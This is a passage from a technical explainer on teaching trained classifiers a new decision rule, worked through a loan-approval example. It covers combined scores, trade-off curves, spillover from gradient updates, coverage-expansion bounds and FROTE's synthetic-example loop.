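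With several rules, the combined score can drop too little to reveal that the model has hardly learned one of them, because the figures it averages may themselves be averages. In the earlier example with three rules, the model disagreed with the smallest rule on four of its five applications. If the three rules together cover 100 of 1,000 applications, those four disagreements lower the coverage-weighted score by only 0.004 and the equal-weight score by only 0.02.

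A combined score can also hide where an improvement came from. Alkan and colleagues give combined scores in their main results and the separate measures in a supplement, where they note that most of the gain comes from better agreement. Someone who reads only the main results couldn't tell this. It is better to report both measures first, each with its change from the unedited model, and then the per-rule figures. A combined score can come after these, as long as its weights are stated.

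Reporting only one measure would be worse. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (2024) analyses a competition to make trained models forget part of their training data. The entry with the best forgetting score had removed 99 percent of the model's weights, and it lost the most once the scoring accounted for how useful the model remained.

### Products and harmonic means

Another way to combine the two measures is to multiply them. In *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems*, Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan (2023) trained image classifiers to satisfy logical constraints. From the last ten rounds of training, they reported the results with the largest product of prediction accuracy and constraint accuracy, which is the share of inputs on which the model satisfies the constraint. In a 2024 draft of a follow-up paper, they explained that they chose the product to avoid focusing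 on only one of the two. Both accuracies cover the whole test set, so they don't separate covered from outside cases.

When one measure is very low, multiplying the two lowers the combined score much more than averaging them does. In the final version of the follow-up, *Comparing differentiable logics for learning with logical constraints* (2024), an ordinary classifier of handwritten digits was 99.17 percent accurate but satisfied a constraint on only 0.02 percent of test images altered to break it. These figures average about 50 percent, but their product is close to zero. The winning version was 91.02 percent accurate and satisfied the constraint on 93.47 percent of the altered images. The runner-up was more accurate, at 92.97 percent, but satisfied the constraint on only 80.82 percent, so someone who cared mainly about accuracy could reasonably prefer it.

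The product therefore also implies a judgement about relative value, though nobody has to state it. In the loan example, one more prediction that follows the rule offsets about 20 errors outside coverage for the unedited model, 12 for edit B and 8 for edit A. The product is 0.83 for edit A and 0.63 for edit B.

Research on editing facts in language models often uses the harmonic mean, which also falls to zero if any of its components does. *Moir* (2026) combines five measures this way, including whether the edit worked and whether related facts stayed the same, because the harmonic mean penalises low values more than an ordinary average does. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) reports three measures separately, along with their harmonic mean, and treats a model as having collapsed once that mean falls to 60 or below. A score of 60 could mean that all three measures are at 60, or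 that two are at 100 and the third is at 33, so readers still need the separate figures to see what went wrong.

### Dominated points and trade-off curves

One model dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one. A dominated model can't come first under any weighted average that gives both measures some weight, so it can be ruled out on these two measures before anyone chooses a weight. Edit B dominates the unedited model because it agrees with the rule more often and is just as accurate outside coverage. Neither edit A nor edit B dominates the other.

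The 2023 experiments by Flinkow and colleagues produced several dominated models. The experiments compared nine logics, or ways of turning a constraint into a term in the training loss. On a dataset of clothing images, the constraint specified which types of clothing resemble each other.

| Logic used in training | Prediction accuracy | Constraint accuracy | Dominated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.55% | 84.31% | Yes, by DL2 |
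| DL2 | 77.88% | 89.15% | No |
| Reichenbach, sigmoidal | 77.06% | 93.63% | No |
| Reichenbach, squared | 76.88% | 95.94% | No |
| Reichenbach | 76.79% | 92.56% | Yes, by both variants |
| Kleene-Dienes | 75.39% | 80.59% | Yes, even by no logic |
| Yager | 74.14% | 80.15% | Yes, even by no logic |
| Goguen | 67.25% | 95.54% | Yes, by the squared variant |
| Łukasiewicz | 64.64% | 97.28% | No |
| Gödel | 63.46% | 91.30% | Yes, by all three Reichenbach versions |

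Flinkow and colleagues summarise their results as a significant gain in constraint accuracy for every logic, with slightly lower prediction accuracy. In the table, however, two logics made both measures worse. DL2 improved both, although its gain in prediction accuracy is only a third of a point and might not hold in another training run.

Removing the dominated models leaves four of the ten. Choosing the Łukasiewicz version over the squared variant would sacrifice 12 points of prediction accuracy for little more than one point of constraint accuracy, which few people would want to do. The sigmoidal variant is undominated but doesn't come first under any weighted average. This matters when a weighted sum guides the training itself.

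The undominated models give an estimate of the trade-off curve, which shows the best outside-coverage performance attainable at each level of agreement. To draw this curve for an editing method, the lender runs the method at several strengths, for example with more or fewer synthetic applicants, plots the two measures for each resulting model, and removes the dominated points. The true curve may lie higher, because untried settings might do better.

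Most methods require a new training run for every point. Seo, Arık and colleagues (2021) avoided this in *Controlling Neural Networks with Rule Representations* by building a network whose rule strength can be adjusted after training. They trained it to predict the motion of a double pendulum with friction, under the rule that the pendulum's energy must not increase. Raising the rule strength made the predictions obey the rule more often but reduced their accuracy. Yet at every setting the network did better on both measures than one trained without the rule. This rule was a law of physics that the data also followed, so learning it could help with prediction. The loan rule contradicts some of the historical labels, so the lender has less reason to expect such a gain.

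### Comparing methods at equal agreement

Edits A and B differ in strength, so their results don't show which editing method is better. B may have preserved more accuracy only because it changed less. The lender could find out by running both methods at several strengths and comparing them where agreement is the same. Suppose it got these results.

| Accuracy outside coverage | At 70% agreement | At 95% agreement |
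|---|---|---|
| Method behind edit A | 89% | 87% |
| Method behind edit B | 90% | 85% |

The two curves cross, with B's method better for a mild edit and A's better for a strict one. Neither the original pair of results nor any combined score could have shown this.

Some research on fairness has drawn distorted comparisons because it applied methods at unequal strength. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, re-examined methods that try to equalise a classifier's error rates across demographic groups. The simplest method leaves the trained model alone and sets a separate acceptance threshold for each group. Researchers had typically used it to make error rates exactly equal, while rival methods equalised them only approximately. Cruz and Hardt extended the simple method to allow any chosen amount of inequality in error rates. They trained 1,000 models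 on each of several tabular datasets and compared methods at the same level of inequality. The simple method, applied to the most accurate model, matched or beat all the others.

That finding concerns error rates across groups, so it doesn't show that simple methods are best for teaching rules. But the problem with the earlier comparisons applies here too. Cruz and Hardt also found that some methods had looked better because they started from a better model, which could happen here as well. To avoid this, the lender should apply both editing methods to the same unedited model.

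The lender can also hold one measure fixed and compare the methods on the other. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of unlearning in language models, varies the strength of each method and compares only versions that have kept the same level of usefulness. The lender could similarly adjust each method until accuracy outside coverage is, say, 89 percent, then check which method produces more agreement with the rules.

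An exact match is often impossible because strength settings come in steps. *Compared to What?* (2026) uses a range instead. It compares unlearned models only if they answer at most 15 percent of the questions they should have forgotten, keep at least 80 percent of the original model's accuracy on the rest, and predict ordinary sentences nearly as well as before. The study set these limits before running its experiments, so no one could pick limits that favoured a particular method. The lender could decide in advance to compare only edits whose agreement is between 93 and 97 percent. The Wilson intervals calculated earlier show that a hundred covered test cases are too few to place an edit reliably in a range this narrow, but a thousand are enough if the model agrees with the rule on 95 percent of them.

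## Why teaching a rule changes predictions elsewhere

The loan rule assigns no label to anyone outside its coverage, yet edit A changed 45 of the 900 predictions there. Sometimes the lender can't avoid this spillover without switching to a different kind of model, as an example with one feature shows.

### When the model is too simple

A lender might have 50 applicants, one of each age from 18 to 67, and a model that knows only their age. The lender has always approved applicants aged 30 or over and rejected the rest. A new rule approves everyone aged 20 to 24, for example for a student loan. The rule covers five applicants and leaves 45 outside.

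Suppose also that the model can only set a minimum age and approve everyone at or above it. Logistic regression, a standard method that adds up weighted features and approves when the total is high enough, works this way when age is its only feature and older applicants get higher totals.

| Approve from age | Agreement with the rule | Correct outside coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 of 5 | 45 of 45 |
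| 27 | 0 of 5 | 42 of 45 |
| 24 | 1 of 5 | 40 of 45 |
| 20 | 5 of 5 | 40 of 45 |

To approve even the 24-year-old, the model must also approve everyone aged 25 to 29, which adds five errors. Lowering the threshold further to 20 adds no more errors. Every other threshold is therefore dominated by 30 or 20, so the trade-off curve has only those two points. Both score 0.90 with coverage weights, but with equal weights the threshold of 20 scores 0.94 and the threshold of 30 scores 0.50.

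A decision tree sorts inputs with a series of yes-or-no tests. With three splits, at ages 20, 25 and 30, it can approve applicants aged 20 to 24, reject those aged 25 to 29 and approve everyone older. It scores 5 of 5 and 45 of 45. The rule and the applicants are the same as before, so the trade-off comes from the model class (the set of models the training method can choose from), not from the rule. Logistic regression can also avoid the trade-off if the lender adds a second feature that equals 1 for applicants aged 20 to 24 and 0 for everyone else.

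Flexibility makes a good solution possible but doesn't guarantee that training will produce it. If the training data contained nobody aged 25 to 29, a tree with a single split at 20 would fit every example, and more splits wouldn't improve the fit. The tree would approve the 25-to-29-year-olds, just as the threshold model does. To prevent this, the lender needs training examples from just outside the rule's coverage as well as from inside it.

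### One training step on one applicant

Training a classifier to follow a rule on the inputs the rule covers tends to change its predictions on other inputs, because the model uses the same parameters for every input. This tends to happen even when the model class contains a model that agrees with the rule and performs well outside its coverage. In logistic regression, the size of the change can be calculated exactly.

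The model multiplies each of an applicant's features, $x$, by its corresponding weight in $w$ and adds up the results. The total, $w \cdot x$, is the logit. The model approves the applicant when the logit is positive, and it estimates the probability that "approve" is correct as $p(x) = 1/(1+e^{-w \cdot x})$.

Gradient descent trains the model in small steps, each of which changes the weights in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. Let $x_c$ be a covered applicant with rule label $y_c$, which is 1 for "approve" and 0 for "reject". For the usual log loss, the gradient is $(p(x_c) - y_c)\,x_c$, so a step of size $\eta$ produces the new weights

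$$w' = w + \eta\,(y_c - p(x_c))\,x_c.$$

The logit of any other applicant $x_o$ then changes by

$$(w' - w) \cdot x_o = \eta\,(y_c - p(x_c))\,(x_c \cdot x_o).$$

A training step on a covered applicant changes the model's score for another applicant by the step size times the model's error on the covered applicant times the inner product of the two applicants' features. This formula doesn't depend on whether the other applicant satisfies the rule's clause, so the step can change scores for applicants the rule doesn't cover.

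Suppose the step size is 0.5 and the covered applicant has features (1, 1). The model gives this applicant a 20 percent chance of approval, but the rule label is "approve", so the error is 0.8. An applicant outside coverage has features (1, 0.5) and a logit of −0.3, and the lender is right to reject them. The inner product of the two applicants' features is 1 × 1 + 1 × 0.5 = 1.5, so the second applicant's logit rises by 0.5 × 0.8 × 1.5 = 0.6, to +0.3, and the model wrongly approves them.

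The covered applicant's logit rises by 0.8, from −1.39 to −0.59, so the model still rejects them. After one step, the edit has caused an error outside coverage and has not yet increased agreement with the rule. A second step on the same applicant raises the covered applicant's logit to just above zero and the other applicant's to about 0.8.

The first feature is 1 for every applicant, which gives the model an intercept. It adds 1 to every inner product, so a step towards "approve" raises everyone's logit unless their other features offset or outweigh it. An applicant with features (1, −1) has an inner product of zero with the covered applicant, so their logit doesn't change, while the logit of an applicant with features (1, −2) falls by 0.4. The logit of an applicant with features (1, 3) rises by 1.6, twice as much as the covered applicant's, so spillover in a linear model isn't confined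 to the people who most resemble the covered ones.

The formula describes the effect of one training step, not the final result of training. If the applicant with features (1, 0.5) is also in the training data with the label "reject", steps on that record lower the applicant's logit again. Spillover is more likely to last where the training data contain few such records.

### The same effect in neural networks

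A neural network computes its logit $z_\theta(x)$ from many parameters $\theta$ in a more complicated way, but for a small step nearly the same formula holds:

$$\Delta z_\theta(x_o) \approx \eta\,(y_c - p(x_c))\;\nabla_\theta z_\theta(x_c) \cdot \nabla_\theta z_\theta(x_o).$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta z_\theta(x)$ measures how strongly the logit at $x$ responds to each parameter. In logistic regression it is $x$, which recovers the earlier formula. In a network, training on one input affects the prediction for another if their logits depend on the same parameters.

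*Better Supervisory Signals by Observing Learning Paths* (2022) derives a version for any number of classes, which splits the change in predicted probabilities into three factors. Two correspond to the error and the product of gradients above. The third depends on how confident the model already is about the other input, and is larger when the predicted probabilities are spread across the classes. In the two-class example above, a logit increase of 0.6 raises an applicant's predicted probability from 43 to 57 percent, but the same increase raises a probability of 98 percent only to 99. Spillover should therefore mostly flip cases the model was unsure about.

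The product of gradients, known as the empirical neural tangent kernel, measures how similar two inputs are for a given model. Two applicants who look different on paper may be similar by this measure. The kernel can change during training, but *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis on how networks learn, assumes that the ranking of inputs by influence stays fairly stable. If that holds for the lender's network, the lender could calculate the products before an edit and check the outside applicants with the largest ones first. This would only guide the testing, because the search for warning signs in language models described earlier found none that works everywhere.

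Experiments on language models fit this account. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) made models forget selected examples and measured how much their answers to the others worsened. Answers worsened more for examples closer to the forgotten ones in the model's internal representation, so the study trained more often on those nearby examples to protect them.

*Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) studied new knowledge instead, training models on questions they had answered wrongly and then retesting them on questions they had answered correctly. Forgetting was concentrated in the questions whose gradients most strongly opposed those of the new examples. These are loss gradients, so they depend on the correct answer. In the loan example, the gradients for the applicants with features (1, 1) and (1, 0.5) oppose each other because one should be approved and the other rejected. If both deserved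 approval, the gradients would point in similar directions, and the step would improve both predictions.

In *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Awano and Suzuki (2026) analysed how such damage can develop in a two-layer network with a separate group of neurons for each of several tasks. They proved that ordinary fine-tuning on a new task can turn another task's neurons towards the new task's feature if the two tasks' feature directions are correlated. As with the two loan applicants, the damage came before the benefit in a simulation with a correlation of 0.3. The other task's neurons reached an alignment of about 0.8 with the new feature before the new task's own neurons had finished learning it.

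A different training procedure on the same network left the second task's neurons almost perfectly aligned with their own feature. This procedure drew nearly all its inputs from the region relevant to the new task and used transformed labels from a smaller model. Awano and Suzuki add that explicit regularisation, which penalises unwanted changes to the parameters, could probably also prevent the forgetting. The amount of spillover therefore depends on the training procedure as well as the network, and some edits avoid most of it by leaving the trained model unchanged.

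### Overlap, resemblance and contradictory labels

The training data also affect how much spillover an edit causes. Alkan and colleagues report that there is generally an inflection point after which adding synthetic examples harms overall performance more than it improves agreement. This point varies with the model and the dataset. They attribute the inflection point to strong overlap between the classes and to too many examples of one class inside the other's region.

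To see how overlap can produce such a point, imagine 100 past applicants just outside coverage whom the model can't tell apart. The lender rejected 55 of them and approved 45, for reasons that the features don't record. The model predicts the majority label, "reject", and gets 55 right. Now the lender adds synthetic approvals inside coverage that the model can't distinguish from this group either. Ten of them produce a tie, and an eleventh makes "approve" the majority label, so the model now gets only 45 of the 100 applicants right. If the lender had rejected 95 of the 100 applicants, it would take 91 synthetic approvals to change the prediction.

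A model can't separate covered from uncovered applicants as sharply as a clause does, partly because many models change their predictions gradually as the inputs change. A 26-year-old and a 27-year-old with the same income and degree are on different sides of the loan rule's boundary, but a model in which age has a small, smooth effect gives them almost the same logit.

Another possible reason is that the model lacks one of the features in the clause. If it receives age and income but not education, no amount of flexibility or training can make it approve a 28-year-old with a Master's degree and reject one without the degree, unless its other features indicate who has it.

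Old labels that contradict the rule make the problem worse, because the lender needs more new examples to outweigh them. Suppose the records contain 40 rejected applicants whom the new rule would approve. If the lender keeps those labels and adds synthetic approvals with similar features, 41 are enough to change the prediction to approval, but raising the estimated probability of approval to 90 percent takes 360. All 360 can also change predictions outside coverage. Alkan and colleagues therefore also tried both relabelling the contradictory records and dropping them.

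### When spillover helps

The lender would want some of the spillover. A 28-year-old with an income of 62,000 and a doctorate falls outside the loan rule, which requires a Master's degree. The lender would presumably want to approve this applicant too, and an edit that raises the logits of similar people may achieve that without another rule. But the historical label is probably "reject", because of the old age limit, so the new approval would count as an error in the test of outside-coverage performance. The lender should look at some of the flipped cases near the rule's boundary before treating a measured loss as damage.

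Research on editing facts in language models has found the same ambiguity. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) measures how similar two facts are in the layer that an edit changes. An edit to one fact is more likely to carry over to the other when they are more similar. This is useful if the second fact should change in a compatible way, but harmful if the two need to change differently.

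Weak supervision, which trains a classifier on labels from cheap and imperfect sources such as rules, relies on helpful spillover. In *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) studied classifiers trained only on inputs the rules cover, using only the rules' labels. Any better-than-chance accuracy on uncovered inputs therefore comes from what the classifier learned on covered ones. Lang and colleagues call this coverage expansion and give conditions that guarantee it.

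The first condition is robustness. Each input $x$ has a neighbourhood $\mathcal{N}(x)$ of similar inputs, such as paraphrases of a text. A classifier $f$ is robust at $x$ if it assigns $x$ and all its neighbours the same class. Let $R(f)$ be the set of inputs where $f$ is robust, and $\overline{R(f)}$ the set where it isn't. A more general version of the theory allows a small share of the neighbours to receive a different class.

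The second is expansion, which requires uncovered inputs to have enough covered neighbours. For a covered set $A$ and an uncovered set $B$, $(c,q)$-expansion means that every subset $U$ of $B$ satisfies

$$P(U \mid B) > q \;\Rightarrow\; P(\mathcal{N}(U) \mid A) > c\,P(U \mid B).$$

For example, if $c$ is 0.8 and $U$ makes up 10 percent of the uncovered inputs, its neighbours must make up more than 8 percent of the covered ones. The theorem requires this only for the sets of robust mistakes and robust correct predictions that a classifier in the model class could produce.

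Together, these conditions limit the number of mistakes outside coverage. Suppose a classifier robustly misclassifies many uncovered inputs of one class. By expansion, those inputs have many covered neighbours of the same class with correct rule labels. By robustness, the classifier gives those neighbours the same wrong class, so it disagrees with their rule labels. A classifier that fits the rule labels well disagrees with few of them, so it can't make many robust mistakes outside coverage.

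Theorem 4.2 turns this into a bound. Let $S_i$ and $T_i$ be the covered and uncovered inputs whose true class is $i$, let $\tilde{y}$ be the rule label and $y$ the true one, and let $\alpha_i$, which must be below one half, be the share of $S_i$ that the rules mislabel. The theorem assumes that $T_i$ expands into both the correctly labelled and the mislabelled parts of $S_i$. It also assumes that $f$ fits the rule labels and is robust enough that $\text{err}(f,\tilde{y} \mid S_i) + P(\overline{R(f)} \mid T_i) < c(1-q-\alpha_i)$. Then

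$$\text{err}(f, y \mid T_i) \le \left(1 + \frac{\alpha_i}{1-2\alpha_i}\right) P(\overline{R(f)} \mid T_i) + \max\left(q,\; \frac{\text{err}(f,\tilde{y} \mid S_i) - c\,\alpha_i}{c\,(1-2\alpha_i)}\right).$$

The error on uncovered inputs is at most the sum of two terms. The first accounts for inputs where the classifier isn't robust. The second grows as the classifier disagrees more with the rule labels and shrinks as expansion gets stronger. Suppose the rules mislabel 10 percent of the covered inputs, the classifier disagrees with 12 percent of the rule labels and is robust everywhere, and $q$ is very small. The bound is then 0.04/0.64, or about 6 percent, with $c = 0.8$, and 17.5 percent with $c = 0.5$. If the classifier is not robust at 5 percent of the uncovered inputs, each bound rises by about 5.6 points.

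### A test with two words

Lang and colleagues tested the theory on film reviews from IMDb, half positive and half negative. One rule labels a review positive if it contains "incredible" more often than "horrible", and the other labels it negative if "horrible" appears more often. The rules covered only 6 percent of the reviews. The classifier was a linear model whose features came from SentenceBERT, a pretrained network that converts text into a vector reflecting its meaning. The researchers used paraphrases as neighbours.

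| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Covered reviews that the rules mislabel | 11% | 33% |
| Disagreement with rule labels on covered reviews | 12% | 29% |
| Error on uncovered reviews | 16% | 29% |
| Bound on that error | 37% | 33% |

The last three rows give the worst values from five training runs. The classifier did much better than guessing on reviews that contain neither word, and its errors stayed below the bounds. On average it classified 81.8 percent of all test reviews correctly, compared with 89.4 percent for the same kind of model trained on true labels.

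The bounds are estimates rather than guarantees, because the researchers left out the term for non-robust inputs and approximated the weakest expansion from only five trained classifiers. The bound for negative reviews is also sensitive to small changes in disagreement. With the rounded published figures, if disagreement rose from 12 to 13 percent, the bound would rise from about 35 to about 64 percent.

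A bag-of-words model, which counts how often each word occurs and ignores word order, learned nothing about uncovered reviews from the same rules. Trained on the rule labels, it did exactly as well as the rules on covered reviews but called every uncovered review negative. The same kind of model reached 84.9 percent when trained on true labels, so it can do the task. But the rule labels can be reproduced from two words alone, and a model that relies on those words isn't robust. For example, its prediction for a glowing review changes if a paraphrase leaves out "incredible".

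In the film test, an uncovered error of 16 or 29 percent is a success because the classifier had no labels outside coverage. The lender's unedited model, by contrast, has already learned from thousands of such labels and is wrong only 10 percent of the time, so the same error rates would be a serious loss. The loan rule also assigns only one class, so a model trained on its labels alone could approve everyone and never disagree with the rule. The theorem gives no bound for uncovered applicants who should be rejected, because no covered applicant has "reject" as a rule label.

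The argument also depends on neighbouring inputs having the same true class. Paraphrases of a film review do, but a 26-year-old and a 27-year-old on either side of the loan rule's age limit may not. If they don't, the robustness that spreads correct labels in the film test would spread the wrong decision from one applicant to the other.

### Later extensions

Some later work provides less information about uncovered inputs than Lang and colleagues do. The main theorem in *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), which studies models that learn from labels they construct themselves, bounds the error on examples the method accepts for training but not on those it rejects. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Enables Fully Automated De Novo Training of Multi-head Mask-RCNN Model* (2025) applied Lang and colleagues' theory to finding cell nuclei in brain images. The error bound was 32 percent and the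 observed error was 17 percent, but both figures are for covered inputs, where a student can correct some of its teacher's mistakes.

The inputs a rule covers may also be unrepresentative. The loan rule, for instance, covers only graduates with good incomes. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, studied a related problem, in which a minority group is too rare in the teacher's training data or in the data the teacher labels for the student. When the student failed to improve on the teacher, they retrained the student on the examples it was most confident about. This consistently did better than the usual fine-tuning and didn't require labeling each example's group.

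Without some true labels, it can also be impossible to tell whether learning from imperfect labels helps. Li and Cai (2026) proved this in *Accuracy Is Not Value* for linear students that minimise squared error. They constructed two situations in which the inputs, the teachers' labels and the trained students are identical, and only the unknown true values differ, so no method can distinguish the two without true labels. The student's mean squared error is 1 higher than that of the teacher it learned from in one situation, and 3 lower in the other. A limited number of true labels can settle the question, and the number needed depends on what the unlabelled data leave unresolved.

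The lender has historical labels for applicants outside coverage, so it can detect much of the harmful spillover. Those labels are least useful for people like the 28-year-old with a doctorate, whom the lender rejected under an age limit it has since lowered.

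## Changing the training data: relabelling and synthetic examples

A lender can teach its classifier the loan rule by changing the training records and retraining it. Because the rule enters only through the data, this works with any training algorithm, including a proprietary one that the lender can run but not inspect. Alkan and colleagues suggest storing the original data, the rules and the new dataset so that an auditor can trace how the model changed.

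### Old records that contradict the rule

The loan rule covers 100 of the 1,000 past applicants in the earlier example. The lender approved 60 of them, all over 30, and rejected the other 40, all aged 27 to 30. It must now decide whether to keep those 40 rejections, relabel them as approvals or drop them.

If an organisation keeps records that contradict the new policy, the training data still reflect the old policy for exactly the people whom the change affects, and any new examples have to outweigh the old ones. Results also seemed to vary more between runs when Alkan and colleagues kept contradictory records. But an organisation that refuses any change to its historical data has to keep these records, unless it will accept training on an altered copy.

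Relabelling turns 40 counterexamples to the rule into 40 examples of it. Nobody has to judge the cases one by one, because the clause determines which records to relabel and the rule determines their new label. This works only if the records contain every feature in the clause and the label represents a decision. If the label records whether the borrower repaid, changing a default to a repayment would put a false fact into the training data.

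Checking a clause can take a lot of work if it means joining several databases or asking a person. *Provenance Guided Incremental Learning Under Evolving Concept Definitions* (Lamaakal, 2026) studies systems whose labels come from an explicit definition that someone later revises. If a transaction threshold falls from 5,000 to 3,000, only transactions between those amounts can change label. The method therefore compares the two definitions and re-examines only the records that the difference could affect. It relabels clear cases automatically, sends ambiguous ones to a person, and updates the model on the results together with a sample of unaffected records.

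On a benchmark of financial, demographic, cybersecurity and graph data, the method re-examined 14.7 percent of the stored records and found 94.6 percent of the affected ones. An update took 179 seconds on average, compared with 993 for relabelling everything and retraining. The updated models were 92.3 percent accurate, but that figure combines affected and unaffected records. For the loan rule, a single database query would find the 40 rejections, so the saving would be small.

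Dropping records is an older remedy for wrong labels. Brodley and Friedl (2011), in *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data*, used a set of classifiers to find and remove suspect examples before training the final model. This improved accuracy with up to 30 percent of the labels wrong. The filters could not identify wrong labels with certainty, and Brodley and Friedl recommend a cautious filter when data are scarce because it removes fewer good examples.

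A rule removes the guesswork, but relevant examples can still be scarce. Once the lender drops its 40 rejections, its records contain no well-paid graduates aged 27 to 30. A decision tree that still splits at age 30 would perfectly fit the remaining records the rule covers, so the model would have no data from which to learn the new age limit.

### Making new applicants from old ones

FROTE can apply any of these three options before adding synthetic applicants, which it makes by adapting SMOTE (Synthetic Minority Over-sampling Technique). Chawla and colleagues introduced SMOTE in 2002 for datasets in which one class is rare. Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues counted more than 34,000 works that cite it, half of them from outside computer science (*SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, 2026).

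SMOTE takes an example $x_i$ of the rare class and finds its $k$ nearest neighbours in the same class, usually five. It picks one of these, $x_j$, at random and places a new example at a random point on the line between the two:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x_i + \lambda\,(x_j - x_i), \qquad \lambda \sim U(0,1).$$

Suppose $x_i$ is a 28-year-old with an income of 62,000 and $x_j$ is a 34-year-old with an income of 80,000. If $\lambda$ is one third, the new applicant is 30 and earns 68,000. A categorical feature such as housing status cannot be interpolated, so the new applicant gets the most common value among the neighbours.

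FROTE starts from records that the rule covers instead of records in a rare class. The neighbours must satisfy the same rule, but their labels don't matter, and the new example gets its label from the rule. (If the rule is probabilistic, FROTE draws the label from the rule's distribution.) A rejected 28-year-old and an approved 34-year-old can therefore produce a synthetic 30-year-old labelled "approve". The new record always satisfies the loan rule, because its age and income lie between those of two applicants who are over 26 and earn more than 50,000, and its degree is the most common one among neighbours who all have a Master's.

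Taking the label from the rule addresses one common criticism of SMOTE. *Stop Oversampling for Class Imbalance Learning* (2022) argues that a synthetic example may not belong to the class it is given. A point between two fraudulent transactions might describe a legitimate one. Under the loan policy, anyone who meets the clause deserves approval by definition, so the label is as reliable as the rule.

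The location of the new examples is a bigger problem. Sakho and Malherbe (2024), in *Do we need rebalancing strategies?*, proved that SMOTE with its default settings tends to reproduce the original points as the dataset grows, and that it generates hardly any points near the edge of the region they occupy. The lender cares about the edge because the policy change moves it from 30 to 26. FROTE uses the same interpolation inside coverage, so it will probably produce few 27-year-olds. It produces no 26-year-olds because they fall outside coverage, so the model has to learn where approval should stop from the historical records.

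### The loop

FROTE adds the synthetic examples in batches:

1. Train a model on the current dataset and calculate its combined score, with equal weights on agreement and F1.
2. Choose a batch of base examples from the covered records.
3. Generate a synthetic example from each of them and give it the rule label.
4. Retrain the model on the current dataset plus the new batch.
5. Keep the batch if the score has improved, or discard it if not, then go back to step 2.

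The loop ends when FROTE has tried a set number of batches or used up its quota of synthetic examples. Alkan and colleagues allowed 200 batches and a quota of half the input dataset's size. Since every batch requires retraining, the lender could wait more than eight days if its model takes an hour to train.

### When the records contain too few covered applicants

FROTE needs a rule to cover at least six records so that it can find five neighbours for a base example. If the rule covers fewer, FROTE relaxes it by removing the condition whose removal adds the most records, and repeats this until the rule covers enough. It takes base examples from the records that the relaxed rule covers, but makes the synthetic examples satisfy the original rule.

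For example, the lender might have no records of applicants who meet all three conditions of the loan rule. Without the income condition, the rule would cover 40 people, and without the degree condition, it would cover 900. FROTE removes the degree condition, creates synthetic applicants by interpolating between some of the 900, and then sets the synthetic applicants' education to "Master's".

The result can be an odd mixture, such as an applicant with a Master's degree and an occupation that hardly any graduates have. *Rule-adhering synthetic data* (2022) offers one way to avoid this. It trained a generator on 2,000 census records and set the probability of impossible combinations to zero, so every generated record obeyed the stated constraints. The lender would first have to list those combinations, and adding the generated records may not improve performance overall. *On the Usefulness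 of Synthetic Tabular Data Generation* (2023) found that popular generative models for tables didn't consistently improve on training with the original data alone.

Whether FROTE relaxes a rule depends only on how many records the rule covers, which could be a problem for a lender that drops its 40 contradictory rejections. The rule still covers 60 applicants, so FROTE doesn't relax it. But all 60 are over 30, and interpolating between them never produces anyone younger, so the synthetic applicants would only repeat what the model already does. The lender could avoid this by writing a separate rule for applicants aged 27 to 30. That rule would cover nobody once the rejections are dropped, so FROTE would relax it and then give the synthetic applicants ages in that range.

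### Choosing base examples

The simplest way to choose base examples is to pick them at random from the records each rule covers. Alkan and colleagues also tried to choose records that would move the model's decision boundary more. They looked at the model's predictions for each record's ten nearest neighbours. If these split about evenly between the record's own class and others, they treated the record as borderline and gave it a weight $w_i$ of 3. All other records got a weight of 1.

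An integer program, an optimisation problem whose variables must be whole numbers, then picks the batch with the largest total weight:

$$\max_{z} \sum_i w_i z_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad k+1 \le \sum_i a_{ri} z_i \le \frac{\eta}{m} \;\text{ for every rule } r.$$

Here $z_i$ is 1 if record $i$ is in the batch and 0 if not, $a_{ri}$ is 1 if rule $r$ covers record $i$, $\eta$ is the batch size and $m$ is the number of rules. The limits stop one rule from filling the whole batch. But with $k = 5$, a batch size of 20 and five rules, the program has to choose at least six and at most four records per rule, which is impossible. Anyone using this version needs larger batches or different limits.

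The extra work of using the integer program brought little benefit. Across 24 combinations of dataset and model, random selection improved the combined score more in 11, the integer program improved it more in 8, and the two tied in 5. The integer program generally needed fewer synthetic examples. For logistic regression on the Nursery dataset, it added examples equal to 3.1 percent of the dataset's size, compared with 14.4 percent for random selection. Alkan and colleagues suggest that random selection may do well because it is less prone to picking records that help only on the training data.

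They also considered estimating the effect of each candidate separately, using a fast approximate model instead of fully retraining. Even this was too slow, because every candidate requires new predictions for the whole dataset. With 10,000 candidates and 10,000 records, that is 100 million predictions for a single batch.

### The experiments

Alkan and colleagues tested FROTE on eight public datasets from the University of California, Irvine (UCI) repository. The datasets range from 569 breast cancer records to 45,222 census records (Adult) and have between two and seven classes. The researchers trained three types of model on each dataset: logistic regression; random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees; and LightGBM, which builds trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it.

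The rules came from an algorithm rather than from experts. The algorithm extracted them from a trained model, and the researchers altered each one by reversing a comparison, changing a value and adding a condition from another rule. They drew sets of 1 to 20 of these rules, each covering 5 to 25 percent of a dataset, and ran each setting 30 to 50 times with a new set each time.

The table gives the average changes on test data with random selection, plus or minus one standard deviation across runs.

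| Dataset | Logistic regression: agreement | Logistic regression: F1 outside coverage | Random forest: agreement | LightGBM: agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | +0.354 ± 0.309 | −0.023 ± 0.026 | +0.020 ± 0.107 | +0.037 ± 0.155 |
| Nursery | +0.131 ± 0.240 | −0.008 ± 0.013 | +0.074 ± 0.226 | +0.082 ± 0.242 |
| Car | +0.109 ± 0.135 | −0.026 ± 0.031 | +0.015 ± 0.069 | +0.024 ± 0.099 |
| Contraceptive | +0.095 ± 0.203 | −0.010 ± 0.025 | +0.059 ± 0.144 | +0.049 ± 0.119 |
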